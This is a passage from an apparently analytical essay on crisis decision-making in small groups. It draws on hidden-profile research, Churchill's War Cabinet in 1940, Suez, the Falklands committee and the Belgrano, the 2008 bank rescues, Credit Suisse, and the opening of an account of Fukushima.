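| Health | Cranes, warehouses | Hospital next door | Port |
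| Defence | Cranes, warehouses | Soldiers already there | Port |
| Transport | Cranes, warehouses | Newly repaired runway | Port |
| All three together | Cranes, warehouses | Hospital, soldiers, runway | Airport |

All three arrive favouring the port because each knows two facts in its favour and only one in favour of the airport. Together, though, they know three facts that favour the airport and two that favour the port. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. In a quick vote all three would wrongly choose the port, and a devil's advocate who knew only about the cranes and warehouses could do little to correct the mistake.

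Discussion may not solve the problem, because facts that everyone knows are more likely to come up than facts only one minister knows. If each minister has a 40 per cent chance of mentioning any fact he knows, the chance that someone mentions the cranes, which all three know about, is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78 per cent. The chance that anyone mentions the runway, which only one knows about, is 40 per cent. This difference arises even if nobody is afraid to speak.

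In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student president. When every member had all the information, 83 per cent of groups picked the best candidate. When the information was divided so that each member saw only some of his strengths, 18 per cent did.

Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod (2012) pooled 65 such studies, with 3,189 groups, in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups with full information. They also mentioned far more of the shared facts than the unshared ones, a difference of two standard deviations. Groups that mentioned more of their unshared information made better decisions. The experimenters designed these problems to mislead,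 so the figures do not show how often real crisis groups make this mistake. But departments hold different information, and a crisis leaves them little time to exchange it.

Real disagreement can help too. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues asked 135 three-person groups to choose among four job candidates. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong favourite almost never chose the best candidate. Groups that disagreed at the start did better, even when none of their members at first favoured the best candidate. A dissenter may therefore help even when wrong, because the others have to explain their reasons and may mention facts they would otherwise have left out.

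### What fits into 24 hours

No government could run an exercise like Solarium in a day, but ExComm exchanged rival plans in less than a day on 19 October 1962. George thought leaders who expect a crisis to disrupt their judgement can improvise safeguards of this kind. The group has to divide its time fairly between the plans, however, which ExComm failed to do.

The hidden-profile research suggests a step that takes even less effort. Before anyone recommends an option, the chair can ask each member for facts that the others may not have, starting with the most junior. The leader should speak last. This might take half an hour and would be particularly useful where a junior official knows something important but tends to defer.

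A red team can also work quickly if officials have chosen its members beforehand. In 2011 Michael Leiter, director of the US National Counterterrorism Center, gave analysts who had not worked on the search for Osama bin Laden about two days to review the evidence that he was living in a compound in Pakistan. One of them put the probability that he was there as low as 40 per cent, while some of the CIA's analysts were more than 90 per cent sure. The review showed President Obama how uncertain the evidence was, but it could not establish whether bin Laden was there. Obama ordered the raid anyway, and bin Laden was in the compound, though this does not show that the lower estimate was unreasonable.

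Artificial intelligence could provide an objector at even shorter notice. Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues (2024) tested a chatbot in this role in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*. Groups made decisions with a recommendation from a separate AI model. When the chatbot argued against that recommendation, the groups showed signs of judging better when to rely on the model. AI systems have become far more capable since, so a current one would probably find better objections. A chatbot has no career to lose by contradicting a president, but ministers could dismiss it as easily as an assigned human critic, because they would know someone had told it to disagree.

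## What did war cabinets gain and lose by being small?

George Ball could argue against the war in Vietnam, but the decision belonged to President Johnson. A dissenter has more power in a British war cabinet, a small group of ministers who run a war on behalf of the full cabinet, because his or her resignation may bring down the government. In May 1940 the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, came close to resigning because he wanted Britain to find out what peace terms it could get.

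### The debate over peace terms in May 1940

Winston Churchill became prime minister on 10 May 1940, the day Germany attacked in the west. His War Cabinet had five members. Churchill, Halifax and the previous prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, were Conservatives, while Clement Attlee and Arthur Greenwood were Labour. By 26 May France was close to defeat and British troops were preparing to escape by sea. Italy was still neutral, and the French government wanted to keep it out of the war by offering Mussolini concessions. Owen, in *Cabinet's Finest Hour*, counts nine secret meetings of ministers between 26 and 28 May.

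The discussion soon moved from Italy to Germany, because Mussolini might act as a go-between with Hitler. *To Continue Alone?* (2010) reconstructs the argument from the minutes and diaries. Halifax thought Britain should now try to preserve its independence rather than defeat Germany completely. He doubted that Hitler would insist on outrageous terms, since Hitler knew his own weaknesses. Halifax argued that Britain could refuse bad terms, but that fighting on might be too great a risk if it could get terms that left it independent.

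Churchill expected any terms to prevent Britain from rearming. He also feared that if ministers went to a conference and then walked out, the country would have lost its will to fight. The main question was therefore whether asking for terms would do harm. Greenwood thought Hitler would hear of the talks and British prestige would suffer, and Attlee worried about public morale.

Churchill's other main argument was weaker. He said that Britain would get no worse terms by fighting on and losing, but a country with a navy and an air force usually has more to bargain with than an occupied one. He did not reject every possible peace. On 27 May he said it would be "one thing" if Hitler would settle for Germany's old colonies and control of Central Europe, but he thought this very unlikely. That afternoon Halifax warned that he and Churchill might have to part ways. They spoke in the garden, where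 Churchill was apologetic and affectionate but conceded nothing. Halifax stayed in the cabinet.

Churchill needed Chamberlain's support. He did not yet lead the Conservative Party, and Citizendium's *Dunkirk and the British war cabinet* notes that the party's large majority in the Commons could have forced him out. Chamberlain at first agreed with Halifax that there was no harm in trying Mussolini. By 28 May he thought mediation straight after a disaster could only go badly, and that Britain would get better terms once it had shown it could hold out. But he still believed that Britain should consider painful terms if they did not threaten its independence, and the minutes record general agreement with him. The War Cabinet rejected the French approach without ruling out later negotiations.

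During a break in the meeting on 28 May, Churchill told about 25 ministers from outside the War Cabinet that there was no chance of giving up the struggle. He then reported to the War Cabinet that he could not remember a gathering of senior politicians expressing themselves so emphatically. Hugh Dalton, one of the ministers, recorded a murmur of approval, little further discussion and a question about evacuating the government. This was a poor form of consultation because the ministers heard only Churchill's side, and the War Cabinet heard about their reaction only from him.

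Churchill also performed several roles that George thought a leader should separate. He chaired the debate, argued for one side, served as his own defence minister and supplied much of the news from France. On 26 May he asked the chiefs of staff whether Britain could hold out, and included an argument for doing so in the question. They answered that it could if the aircraft industry withstood the bombing, which they believed it would. His colleagues also knew too little about the United States to challenge his optimism. In June he told them that the country would enter the war before Hitler turned on Britain, perhaps within a fortnight, but it did not enter until December 1941.

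The historian John Lukacs, in *Five Days in London, May 1940* (1999), argued that Hitler was never closer to winning the war than during those five days, and credited Churchill with stopping him. Other historians are kinder to Halifax. *To Continue Alone?* finds that Churchill relied on assertion at least as much as Halifax did, though ministers' distrust of Hitler made Churchill's case very strong. David Reynolds subtitled his 1985 essay on the decision "Right Policy, Wrong Reasons". Halifax asked a sensible question but had no good answer to the danger that merely opening talks would weaken Britain.

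The five men had a broad mandate for such a small group. Chamberlain and Attlee led the two largest parties, and the Liberal leader, Archibald Sinclair, joined the discussions about peace. All three parties therefore shared responsibility for fighting on, and Churchill and Halifax could not settle the matter between themselves. Their mandate was weaker outside Britain. The high commissioners of Australia and the other Dominions had no vote on the decision, and Chamberlain was to tell them that Britain would not give in.

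### Suez: a small group with a smaller one inside it

In July 1956 Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the company that ran the Suez Canal. Anthony Eden, by then prime minister, formed the Egypt Committee, a core of about six senior Conservative ministers, to manage the response.

An even smaller circle made the most important decision. On 14 October two French visitors suggested to Eden that Israel should attack Egypt, so that Britain and France could intervene as if to separate the two sides. The three countries signed a secret agreement to do this at Sèvres, near Paris, on 24 October. Eden confided in a few senior colleagues. The full cabinet knew of secret talks with the Israelis, but Eden did not show it the agreement. On 25 October the cabinet agreed in principle to intervene if Israel attacked, without knowing that Britain had already helped to arrange the attack.

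Israel attacked on 29 October, and British and French troops landed a week later. The United States refused to support the pound, and Britain accepted a ceasefire on 6 November. In December, Eden falsely told the Commons that the government had not known in advance that Israel would attack. He had ordered Britain's copy of the agreement destroyed, but Israel kept its own. He resigned in January 1957, and no official inquiry followed.

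Eden had kept the Foreign Office's chief legal adviser, Gerald Fitzmaurice, out of the planning because Fitzmaurice thought the use of force was unlawful. A wider group might still not have stopped the operation, since Treasury officials had warned the chancellor, Harold Macmillan, that Britain needed American support to protect the pound, and he backed the plan anyway. But Eden's secrecy clearly made ministers responsible for a policy whose real purpose most of them did not know.

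### The Falklands committee of 1982

Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, a British territory in the South Atlantic, on 2 April 1982. Thatcher (2015), in *Memoir of the Falklands War*, recalled that Macmillan visited her soon afterwards and advised her to run the campaign through a small committee and deal with economic questions separately. The advice was odd because Macmillan had been chancellor during Suez, when the pound's weakness forced Britain to stop. Thatcher followed it and left her chancellor off the committee. His absence does not seem to have done much harm, perhaps because the United States openly supported Britain from 30 April.

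The committee had five ministers, all Conservatives: Thatcher, William Whitelaw (home secretary), Francis Pym (foreign secretary), John Nott (defence secretary) and Cecil Parkinson (party chairman). Admiral Terence Lewin, chief of the defence staff, and Antony Acland, the senior official at the Foreign Office, attended regularly. The attorney general, Michael Havers, joined within a few meetings because ministers repeatedly had to decide what counted as self-defence under the UN Charter.

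Ministers met almost daily, according to a letter from Thatcher in Hansard (1984). They usually heard a report on the last 24 hours, took urgent military decisions and then turned to diplomacy. On Sundays they had lunch with the military chiefs at Chequers, the prime minister's country house, before a longer discussion. The group was an official cabinet committee with a secretariat, unlike the informal meetings Tony Blair later favoured.

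Being small helped the group decide quickly. At its first meeting, on 7 April, it could not agree on whether to announce a 200-mile exclusion zone around the islands. It met again that evening in Thatcher's room at the Commons. Pym wanted to wait because the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, was arriving the next day to seek a settlement. The others overruled him, and Nott announced the zone that night. Thatcher wrote that this pattern "was to be repeated many times".

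Pym's dissent sometimes improved the discussion. On 24 April he was willing to accept a draft settlement from Haig that Thatcher thought would allow almost unlimited Argentine immigration. Nott proposed that Britain make no comment and ask Haig to put the draft to Argentina first. Argentina rejected the draft, so the committee did not have to make a choice that could have split it.

The full cabinet kept some control over the main decisions. It sent the fleet, and early in May it attached three conditions to a peace plan from the United States and Peru. On 18 May the committee met to decide whether to land troops. Whitmore records in *Falklands* that Lewin asked for all three heads of the armed services to attend. Thatcher asked each for his own judgement, and they told her that the ships would be vulnerable but that waiting could lead to more deaths. The committee approved the landing unanimously,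 but it could still cancel the operation after the cabinet met two days later.

### The sinking of the Belgrano

The committee's most disputed decision came on 2 May. Two days earlier, ministers had changed the rules of engagement, which govern when forces may fire, to allow an attack on Argentina's aircraft carrier outside the exclusion zone. The navy then lost track of the carrier, but the submarine Conqueror was following the cruiser General Belgrano and two destroyers armed with Exocet missiles just outside the zone. Argentine aircraft had attacked the British fleet on 1 May, and the fleet's commander, Admiral Sandy Woodward, believed the carrier and the cruiser were closing in from opposite sides. He feared Conqueror would lose the Belgrano in shallow water, so he asked for permission to attack.

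The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Falklands* lists Thatcher, Whitelaw, Nott, Parkinson, Havers, Lewin, Acland and Admiral John Fieldhouse as meeting at Chequers at 12.45 p.m. Thatcher wrote in *Letter to Denzil Davies MP (General Belgrano)* that ministers agreed to the request at about 1 p.m., which suggests a very short discussion. Conqueror torpedoed the cruiser just before 8 p.m., and more than 320 of its crew died.

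The Belgrano had turned round at 9 a.m. and sailed west for several hours. Conqueror's crew reported the Belgrano's course to naval headquarters before the attack, but according to a ministerial answer in Hansard, there was no evidence that anyone told ministers. Thatcher maintained that the course was irrelevant because of the threat the ship posed. That is a reasonable military argument, because the Belgrano could have turned back after Conqueror lost track of it, but officers had decided on the ministers' behalf that the information did not matter.

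In a group of five, one absence can remove most of the opposition. Pym, the member most likely to object, was in the United States during the Chequers meeting on 2 May. The day before, he had asked in writing whether Argentina needed another warning. The *Belgrano Papers* also describe a minute in which he and Havers warned that attacking the carrier outside the zone was likely to be illegal. Havers was at Chequers, and Acland represented the Foreign Office, but as an official Acland lacked a foreign secretary's authority to oppose the prime minister.

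Conqueror sighted the Belgrano on 1 May, but on 4 May Nott told the Commons that the navy had detected it on 2 May, closing on British ships. Thatcher did not correct the date until April 1984. By then the Labour MP Tam Dalyell was arguing that she had sunk the ship to wreck the Peruvian peace plan. Clive Ponting, a defence official, secretly encouraged Dalyell's questions and leaked documents to him. The government prosecuted Ponting, but a jury acquitted him in February 1985. Michael Heseltine, who had succeeded Nott, told MPs that Ponting had himself first advised against answering Dalyell's questions (Hansard).

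In a report that July, the Commons Foreign Affairs Committee found that the attack was militarily justified and that news of the ship's turn would not have changed this, according to NZPA's *Belgrano sinking 'justified'*. It also found no reason to doubt that ministers had been unaware of the Peruvian plan, but criticised them for keeping MPs uninformed for too long. Labour members called the decision hasty and wanted an inquiry with access to secret intelligence, but lost the vote by six to four. The NZ Herald's *New Belgrano theory* reports that Lawrence Freedman's official history also concluded that the motive was military. Thatcher said that news of the plan first reached London at 11.15 p.m., more than three hours after the attack. The evidence for a political motive is therefore weak, but the complaint that ministers misinformed Parliament is well founded.

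### Three groups of similar size

| | May 1940 | Suez, 1956 | Falklands, 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core members | Five | About six, with a smaller inner circle | Five |
| Parties | Conservative and Labour, with the Liberal leader joining | Conservative | Conservative |
| Expert advice | Chiefs of staff, who received a slanted question | Eden excluded the main legal critic | Military, diplomatic and legal advisers attended regularly |
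| Link to other ministers | Churchill briefed about 25 of them before the debate ended | The full cabinet did not see the secret agreement | The full cabinet sent the fleet and could still stop the landing |
| Later scrutiny | Historians, after the minutes became public | No official inquiry | A parliamentary committee examined the Belgrano decision |

Size can't explain the differences between the two committees. Thatcher's, like Eden's, drew its members from one party, but its lawyer attended its meetings and the full cabinet knew what it was approving. It is hard to judge from the outcomes how much this helped, because the United States supported Britain in 1982 and opposed it in 1956.

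Including several parties also has a drawback. The 1940 coalition gave a broad mandate to the decision to fight on, but it left no large party outside the government with a reason to investigate how ministers had reached that decision. Churchill could write in his memoirs that the question of fighting on alone never reached the War Cabinet's agenda, although the Museum of the Prime Minister's *The Cabinet Crisis, May 1940* points out that this was not quite true. In 1982 Labour was in opposition, and its MPs' questions helped to force a correction within two years.

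## How were banks rescued overnight in 2008?

Officials rescuing a bank usually have to finish before the markets open, whereas Thatcher's ministers could break off a meeting and return to the question that evening. On Friday, 12 September 2008, American officials had about 48 hours to save Lehman Brothers, an investment bank with roughly $600 billion in assets, because trading in Asia would begin on Sunday night, New York time.

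### Why the deadline was real

Banks borrow for short periods and lend for long ones, so even a sound bank can't repay all its lenders at once. Suppose a bank has 10 in cash and loans worth 90. It owes 95, of which 40 is due tomorrow. The lenders owed that 40 normally renew, but a false rumour that the bank is failing leads them all to ask for their money. The bank now needs another 30 in cash. If it can sell its loans quickly only at 20 per cent below their value, it has to sell 37.5 worth. That leaves it with loans worth 52.5 and debts of 55, so it is now insolvent.

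Lehman was very exposed to this danger. According to the economist Laurence Ball's *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* (2016), Lehman relied on more than $200 billion of repos, short-term loans secured on securities, which it renewed continuously. In the week of 8 September lenders stopped renewing them, and by Friday Lehman had almost no cash.

Fear of starting a run also kept officials from preparing for one. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *September 2008* says that Patrick Parkinson, an official at the Federal Reserve (the American central bank), wanted details of Lehman's derivatives contracts that August. Colleagues in New York were "very reluctant" to ask for the main agreements because the request would send a "huge negative signal". Officials were still working on a plan for an investment bank's failure when Lehman collapsed.

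### The Lehman weekend

Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson opened the meeting with twelve bank chiefs at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York on Friday evening. He ran the talks with Timothy Geithner, the New York Fed's president, and Christopher Cox, head of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Federal Reserve Chairman Ben Bernanke stayed in Washington in case he had to convene the Fed's board to approve an emergency loan.

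Paulson told the bankers to help finance Lehman's worst assets so that another bank would buy the rest, and to plan for a bankruptcy in case no one did. The government would contribute "not one penny". *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (Valukas, 2010), from the bankruptcy court's investigation, shows that this was partly a bluff. A New York Fed plan of 10 September proposed setting a maximum loan and hiding it from the bankers, so that they would put up their own money. Geithner later said that the Fed would have helped to finance a willing buyer.

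Two banks were interested in buying Lehman. Bank of America thought Lehman had overvalued its assets, and it wanted government support. On Saturday it agreed to buy Merrill Lynch instead, which left Barclays, a British bank. By Sunday the other banks had agreed to finance some of Lehman's assets, though accounts of the amount range from $20 billion to $30 billion.

Barclays' deal to buy Lehman failed over a guarantee. The New York Fed wanted Barclays to stand behind Lehman's trades until the takeover was complete, so that customers would keep dealing with Lehman. British rules required a shareholder vote on such a guarantee, which would have taken a month or two. Britain's Financial Services Authority refused to waive the vote, and the chancellor, Alistair Darling, later confirmed that he had vetoed the deal. He did not want British taxpayers to be responsible for a large American bank.

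New York Fed officials said the refusal stunned them, although Darling had told Paulson on Friday that Barclays must not take on too much risk, and the Fed's own plan had listed shareholder approval and foreign regulators as unresolved problems. The group in New York built a rescue around Barclays without first agreeing conditions with the people in London who could block the deal.

Lehman filed for bankruptcy at 1.45 a.m. on Monday, 15 September. The New York Fed learned only then that Lehman's London business had depended on its American parent for all its cash.

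### Did the law prevent a rescue?

The Federal Reserve Act allowed emergency loans to investment banks only if the loans were "secured to the satisfaction" of the reserve bank making them. Bernanke said in 2010 that officials could have saved Lehman only by breaking the law. Thomas Baxter (2010), the New York Fed's general counsel, testified that the New York Fed had no power to give a "naked" guarantee, one without security or a limit. He added that a public guarantee would have been unwise, because if Lehman's condition worsened, Barclays could have walked away and left taxpayers with the loss.

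Baxter explains why the Fed did not replace the Barclays guarantee. Ball asks whether the Fed could instead have given Lehman a secured loan once the deal had failed. He estimates that Lehman had assets of about $570 billion and similar debts, of which $115 billion was unsecured and not due for at least a year. In the worst possible run, it would have needed $455 billion (570 − 115) and could have offered $570 billion of assets as security. Ball thinks $88 billion would have been enough to keep Lehman open for weeks or months. Lehman had at least $131 billion of assets that an existing Fed lending programme accepted.

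Some economists doubt this. Money and Banking's *The Lender of Last Resort and the Lehman Bankruptcy* questions whether Lehman was solvent, whether the Fed could lend to an insolvent firm and whether a loan would have limited the crisis. The law blog Notice & Comment argues that the Fed had to believe sincerely that the collateral was sound. Other banks thought Lehman had overvalued its property and private equity by $15 billion to $30 billion, which would put it close to insolvency. But Ball had already allowed for this, and his worst-case loan would have exceeded the value of the assets only if they had lost another fifth of their value.

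Ball's evidence about motive is stronger than his evidence about what a loan would have achieved. He found no discussion of the legal limits in records from before the bankruptcy. Eight days after it, Bernanke told Congress that the Fed and the Treasury had "declined to commit public funds", and did not mention the law. Paulson had said he could not be "Mr. Bailout", and his chief of staff wrote that a rescue would be "horrible in the press". Ball concludes that Paulson made the decision, although the power to lend belonged to the Fed. If so, the group failed the test of legal authority in an unusual way, because Fed officials deferred to Paulson on a decision that was legally theirs.

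### A day later, $85 billion for AIG

AIG, a huge insurer, had sold contracts that protected other firms against losses on mortgage securities. As those securities lost value and its own credit rating fell, it had to hand over more and more cash as collateral. When Citigroup's chief executive asked on Friday evening whether the group would discuss AIG, Geithner replied, "Let's focus on Lehman." On Sunday AIG's chief executive, Robert Willumstad, asked for a $40 billion loan, and Geithner refused.

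On Monday three agencies cut AIG's credit rating, which triggered another $20 billion in payments. Geithner had asked Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase to organise a private rescue, and they drafted terms for a $75 billion loan but could not raise the money. On Tuesday morning Geithner, Paulson and Bernanke decided by telephone that bankruptcy would be worse than a loan. The Fed's board approved the loan by five votes to none. The New York Fed used the banks' terms, but increased the loan by $10 billion as a cushion and demanded 79.9 per cent of the company. Its security staff collected share certificates from AIG's headquarters on foot. The Federal Reserve Board (2008) announced the loan at 9 p.m.

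The Congressional Oversight Panel's *The AIG Rescue, Its Impact on Markets, and the Government's Exit Strategy* (2010) rejected officials' claim that they had faced a "binary choice" between bankruptcy and a full rescue of AIG. It argued that officials could have started earlier, combined public and private money, or made the loan conditional on AIG's trading partners accepting less than they were owed. The Fed replied that none of these options was workable during a panic, according to Truthout's *Oversight panel feds jumped too soon to bail out AIG*.

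Both sides have a point, because the options shrank over time. Early on Tuesday, New York Fed staff proposed a third option, which was to let the parent company fail while protecting about $38 billion of contracts linked to workers' pensions. This needed an act of Congress, and AIG had only hours left. On Sunday there would have been more time to ask other banks for money. The Fed was not AIG's supervisor, and GAO concluded in its *Review of Federal Reserve System Financial Assistance to American International Group, Inc* (2011) that officials could ease the time pressure by collecting information in advance or seeking private solutions sooner.

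The panel also criticised the mix of people involved, who all saw the problem as bankers or bank regulators. Goldman Sachs helped lead the private talks even though AIG owed it money under its contracts. The law firm Davis Polk & Wardwell told the Fed that the banks were withdrawing and began working for the Fed within minutes. No one in these talks had the job of arguing that AIG's trading partners should share the loss, though none of this proves that anyone acted improperly.

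The aid to AIG eventually reached $182 billion. In 2010 the Congressional Budget Office expected taxpayers to lose $36 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Assistance for AIG* (2017) puts the actual cash loss to the Treasury's bailout fund at $12.5 billion. Gains on the rest of the aid more than covered that loss, so the government made a profit overall, but this doesn't show whether the Fed could have negotiated better terms.

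### Ireland guarantees €440 billion

Two weeks after Lehman's bankruptcy, Anglo Irish Bank, which lent mainly to property developers, was running out of cash. On the evening of 29 September, the Irish prime minister, Brian Cowen, met the finance minister, Brian Lenihan, and the attorney general, Paul Gallagher, at Government Buildings in Dublin. The governor of the central bank, the heads of the financial regulator and senior civil servants also attended. The chairmen and chief executives of the two largest banks, AIB and Bank of Ireland, waited outside and joined the meeting for part of the night.

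By morning the Irish government had decided to guarantee the deposits and most of the borrowing of six banks for two years. Carswell, in *The big gamble*, puts the total at €440 billion, more than twice the country's annual output. The rest of the cabinet approved the guarantee by telephone during the night, a procedure Irish officials call an "incorporeal" cabinet. A minister woken by such a call could hardly have studied the banks' accounts or heard a colleague's objections.

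Lenihan, the main dissenter, began the night wanting to nationalise Anglo, and witnesses disagree about whether he was persuaded or overruled. David Doyle, the finance department's top official, told the parliamentary inquiry that Lenihan changed his mind during the debate. But Doyle also said that Cowen took Lenihan out for a private talk late that night and returned to announce the guarantee (TheJournal.ie, 2015). Patrick Honohan, who became governor of the central bank in 2009, said that someone had overruled Lenihan (TheJournal.ie, 2015). Doyle was in the room and Honohan was not, but Lenihan may have given way to the prime minister without being persuaded.

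Merrill Lynch, which was advising the government, warned in a memo just before the meeting that a blanket guarantee could exceed €500 billion and damage the state's credit. The memo would have been a good basis for arguing against the plan, but no one of Cowen's rank was there to do so.

Three inquiries followed. In *The Irish Banking Crisis*, Honohan, Donovan and colleagues (2010) accepted that the government needed some broad guarantee but thought this one covered too much. It included bonds that investors already held, although guaranteeing those brought in no new money. It also included some subordinated debt, whose holders are supposed to take losses early. Lenihan replied in the Irish parliament (Oireachtas, 2010) that none of the guaranteed subordinated debt at Anglo or Irish Nationwide, another of the six, had fallen due during the two years. His reply does not cover the much larger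 amount of ordinary bonds.

Peter Nyberg, a former Finnish official, led the second inquiry. The Commission of Investigation into the Banking Sector in Ireland's *Misjudging Risk* (2011) describes the guarantee as policy made with insufficient information, and discusses herding and groupthink as causes of the wider banking failure. Regulators told ministers that all six banks were solvent, but the Irish Times' *Banking Inquiry report* notes that officials removed that word from the public announcement. The state later put about €29 billion into Anglo alone, so the assurance was badly wrong about what the bank's loans were worth.

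The third, the parliamentary inquiry, heard more than twenty witnesses about the night of the guarantee, but the Oireachtas Banking Inquiry's *The Guarantee* had to rely mostly on their memories. The inquiry rejected the claim that panicking officials had invented the guarantee overnight. Officials had recorded it as an option in January, February and June 2008, according to The Irish Times' *Five things we've learned from the report*, and an official crisis group had existed since July 2007. The inquiry also found that Anglo could have opened the next morning without the guarantee, TheJournal.ie reported. If that is right, the central bank could have lent Anglo emergency cash for a few days, giving ministers until the weekend to examine the alternatives.

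Honohan said the guarantee left the country "in suspended animation for two years". He told the Oireachtas Banking Inquiry that closing or restructuring a bank would have obliged the government to pay its creditors immediately. The guarantee greatly reduced the government's chances of making investors bear the losses from the banks' bad loans, though it did not cause those loans.

### Britain buys shares instead

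Britain announced its rescue on 8 October, nine days after the Dublin meeting began. A small Treasury team had prepared it with two ministers, Shriti Vadera and Paul Myners, and bankers from UBS. Peter Sands, who ran Standard Chartered, also contributed. Like AIG's rescuers, some of these advisers worked for banks with an interest in the result.

Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) nearly collapsed before ministers could announce the plan. On 7 October its shares fell by more than a third, and its chairman told Darling it would run out of money within hours. The Bank of England kept it open with secret loans that peaked at £36.6 billion. This gave ministers time to announce the plan before the markets opened and to settle each bank's share of the money over the following weekend.

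The British government offered the banks up to £50 billion in capital, in return for shares. It also offered to guarantee up to £250 billion of their new borrowing, for a fee, if they raised enough capital. The Irish guarantee had covered old debts and left the banks short of capital, whereas the British plan dealt with the losses that had frightened lenders. On 13 October the Treasury announced £37 billion for RBS, Lloyds TSB and HBOS.

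| Rescue | Preparation | Information | Room to change course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lehman | Six months of monitoring but no finished plan for a failure | Fed staff inside the bank, who missed how its London business was funded | None after the bankruptcy |
| AIG | Very little before the last weekend | Hurried estimates by AIG and bankers | The government could revise the loan and sell its shares |
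| Ireland | Nine months of discussing a guarantee | Assurances from regulators who had misjudged the banks | Very little for two years |
| Britain | A detailed plan for all the large banks | The regulator's estimates of the capital each bank needed | The Treasury could add capital and later sell its shares |

Irish officials had considered a guarantee for months, so planning alone does not explain the differences. But they had not found out what the banks' loans were worth, so they could not tell how much the guarantee might cost. Independent information would have helped more than another discussion of the same option.

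British officials were also wrong about the banks. RBS received £20 billion in the first round and eventually needed £45.5 billion. But the Treasury could correct this mistake by buying more shares, and it sold the last of them in 2025, with a total loss of about £10 billion. Being able to correct a decision therefore mattered most where officials had poor information. The comparison is not entirely fair to Ireland, whose banks were much larger relative to its economy. The British also had more practice, having dealt with a run on Northern Rock in September 2007.

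### Credit Suisse, March 2023

Swiss officials began preparing for the failure of Credit Suisse, the country's second-largest bank, in the autumn of 2022, after customers withdrew large sums. A new run started in mid-March 2023. On Wednesday, 15 March, the Swiss National Bank offered up to 50 billion francs in loans, but the run continued. On Sunday evening the government announced that UBS, the largest Swiss bank, would buy Credit Suisse for 3 billion francs.

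The government issued an emergency decree that let the two banks merge without a shareholder vote, the requirement that had stopped Barclays in 2008. It also promised to cover up to 9 billion francs of UBS's losses and guaranteed 100 billion francs of central bank loans. Six members of parliament approved these commitments on the legislature's behalf. The lower house voted against them in April, but by then its vote had no legal effect. UBS gave up both guarantees that August, and they had cost taxpayers nothing.

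In December 2024, a parliamentary commission of inquiry blamed Credit Suisse's managers for the collapse and credited the authorities with preventing a global financial crisis. But it criticised FINMA, the financial regulator, for easing the bank's capital requirements in 2017, and found that the finance ministry had told the rest of the government too little in the autumn of 2022. Switzerland had also been slow to pass a law allowing state-backed loans to a failing bank, so ministers had to create that power by decree during the crisis.

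The most disputed part of the rescue was FINMA's order that Credit Suisse write off about 16.5 billion francs of special bonds designed to absorb losses, although shareholders, who normally lose everything first, received 3 billion. In October 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that FINMA had no legal basis for the order. It found that Credit Suisse had still met its capital requirements, so the event that would have allowed a write-off under the bonds' terms had not occurred. The court left open how to undo the write-off, and FINMA and UBS appealed to the Federal Supreme Court.

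## What must a crisis group do besides choose, and how did Japan's fare in 2011?

In March 2011 Japan's prime minister, Naoto Kan, and a few colleagues had to find out what was happening at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant, get several organisations to act and explain events to the public, often before they had any options to choose between. The Swiss officials who rescued Credit Suisse, by contrast, knew roughly what was wrong with the bank, so most of their work that weekend was choosing a remedy. An earthquake struck Japan at 2.46 p.m. on 11 March, and about 50 minutes later a tsunami flooded the plant. The plant lost almost all its electricity, and with it the means to cool its reactors and most of the instruments that showed their condition. Over the next four days three reactor cores melted.

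### Five tasks

In *The Politics of Crisis Management* (2005, second edition 2016), Arjen Boin, Paul 't Hart, Eric Stern and Bengt Sundelius divide a crisis leader's work into five tasks. In *The Crisis Approach* (2017), Boin, 't Hart and Kuipers describe what makes each task hard.

| Task | What leaders have to do | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Sense-making | Work out what is happening from incomplete and conflicting reports | Important signals get lost among the others, or leaders settle on the wrong explanation |
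| Deciding and coordinating | Make the hard choices and get separate organisations to carry them out | Agencies fight over who is in charge, or orders from the top stop people on the spot from improvising |
| Meaning-making | Give the public a credible account of what is happening and why the response is right | Officials speak late or inconsistently, and people believe someone else's account |
| Accounting | Explain afterwards what they did, and answer for it | The inquiry turns into a hunt for culprits |
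| Learning | Change plans, organisations and laws | Politicians pick the lessons that suit them |

A group can do one of these well and still fail at another. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in the United States, the operators responded correctly to the problem they thought they had, which made the real one worse. In the Belgrano affair, the clearest failure came after the decision, when ministers misinformed Parliament.

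Blame politics affects the last two tasks most. Boin, 't Hart and McConnell (2008), in *Conclusions the politics of crisis exploitation*, describe a crisis as a contest between rival accounts of how serious it was, what caused it, who was responsible and what should change. The outcome can save a leader who performed poorly or bring down a competent one. People who expect punishment also have good reason to hide their mistakes, so the organisation may not hear about the errors it most needs to correct. 't Hart (2013), in *After Fukushima*, adds that a frightened government may instead rush into sweeping reforms to look determined, without having learned much.

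### Two groups in one building

Three outside inquiries reported on Fukushima in 2012. Kan's cabinet appointed one, parliament appointed another, and a private foundation started by the journalist Yoichi Funabashi ran the third. TEPCO, the plant's owner, also investigated itself. The government's nuclear emergency headquarters had kept no minutes, so the inquiries relied heavily on interviews and on recordings of TEPCO's video conferences. The Cabinet Secretariat's *Emergency Responses Required and Taken by Governments and Other Bodies*, a chapter of the government committee's final report, gives an hour-by-hour account of the prime minister's office.

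Under the official plan, senior officials from each ministry would meet in a crisis centre in the basement of the prime minister's office, gather information, agree on a response and report to Kan. He went down to the centre at about 8.30 p.m. on the first evening, found it too crowded and noisy, and moved to a small room on the mezzanine above it. Chief cabinet secretary Yukio Edano, industry minister Banri Kaieda and two aides joined him. So did Nuclear Safety Commission chair Haruki Madarame, senior TEPCO executive Ichiro Takekuro and an official from NISA, the nuclear regulator. During the night Kan went up to his office on the fifth floor. The others followed the next evening, partly because mobile phones did not work in the basement.

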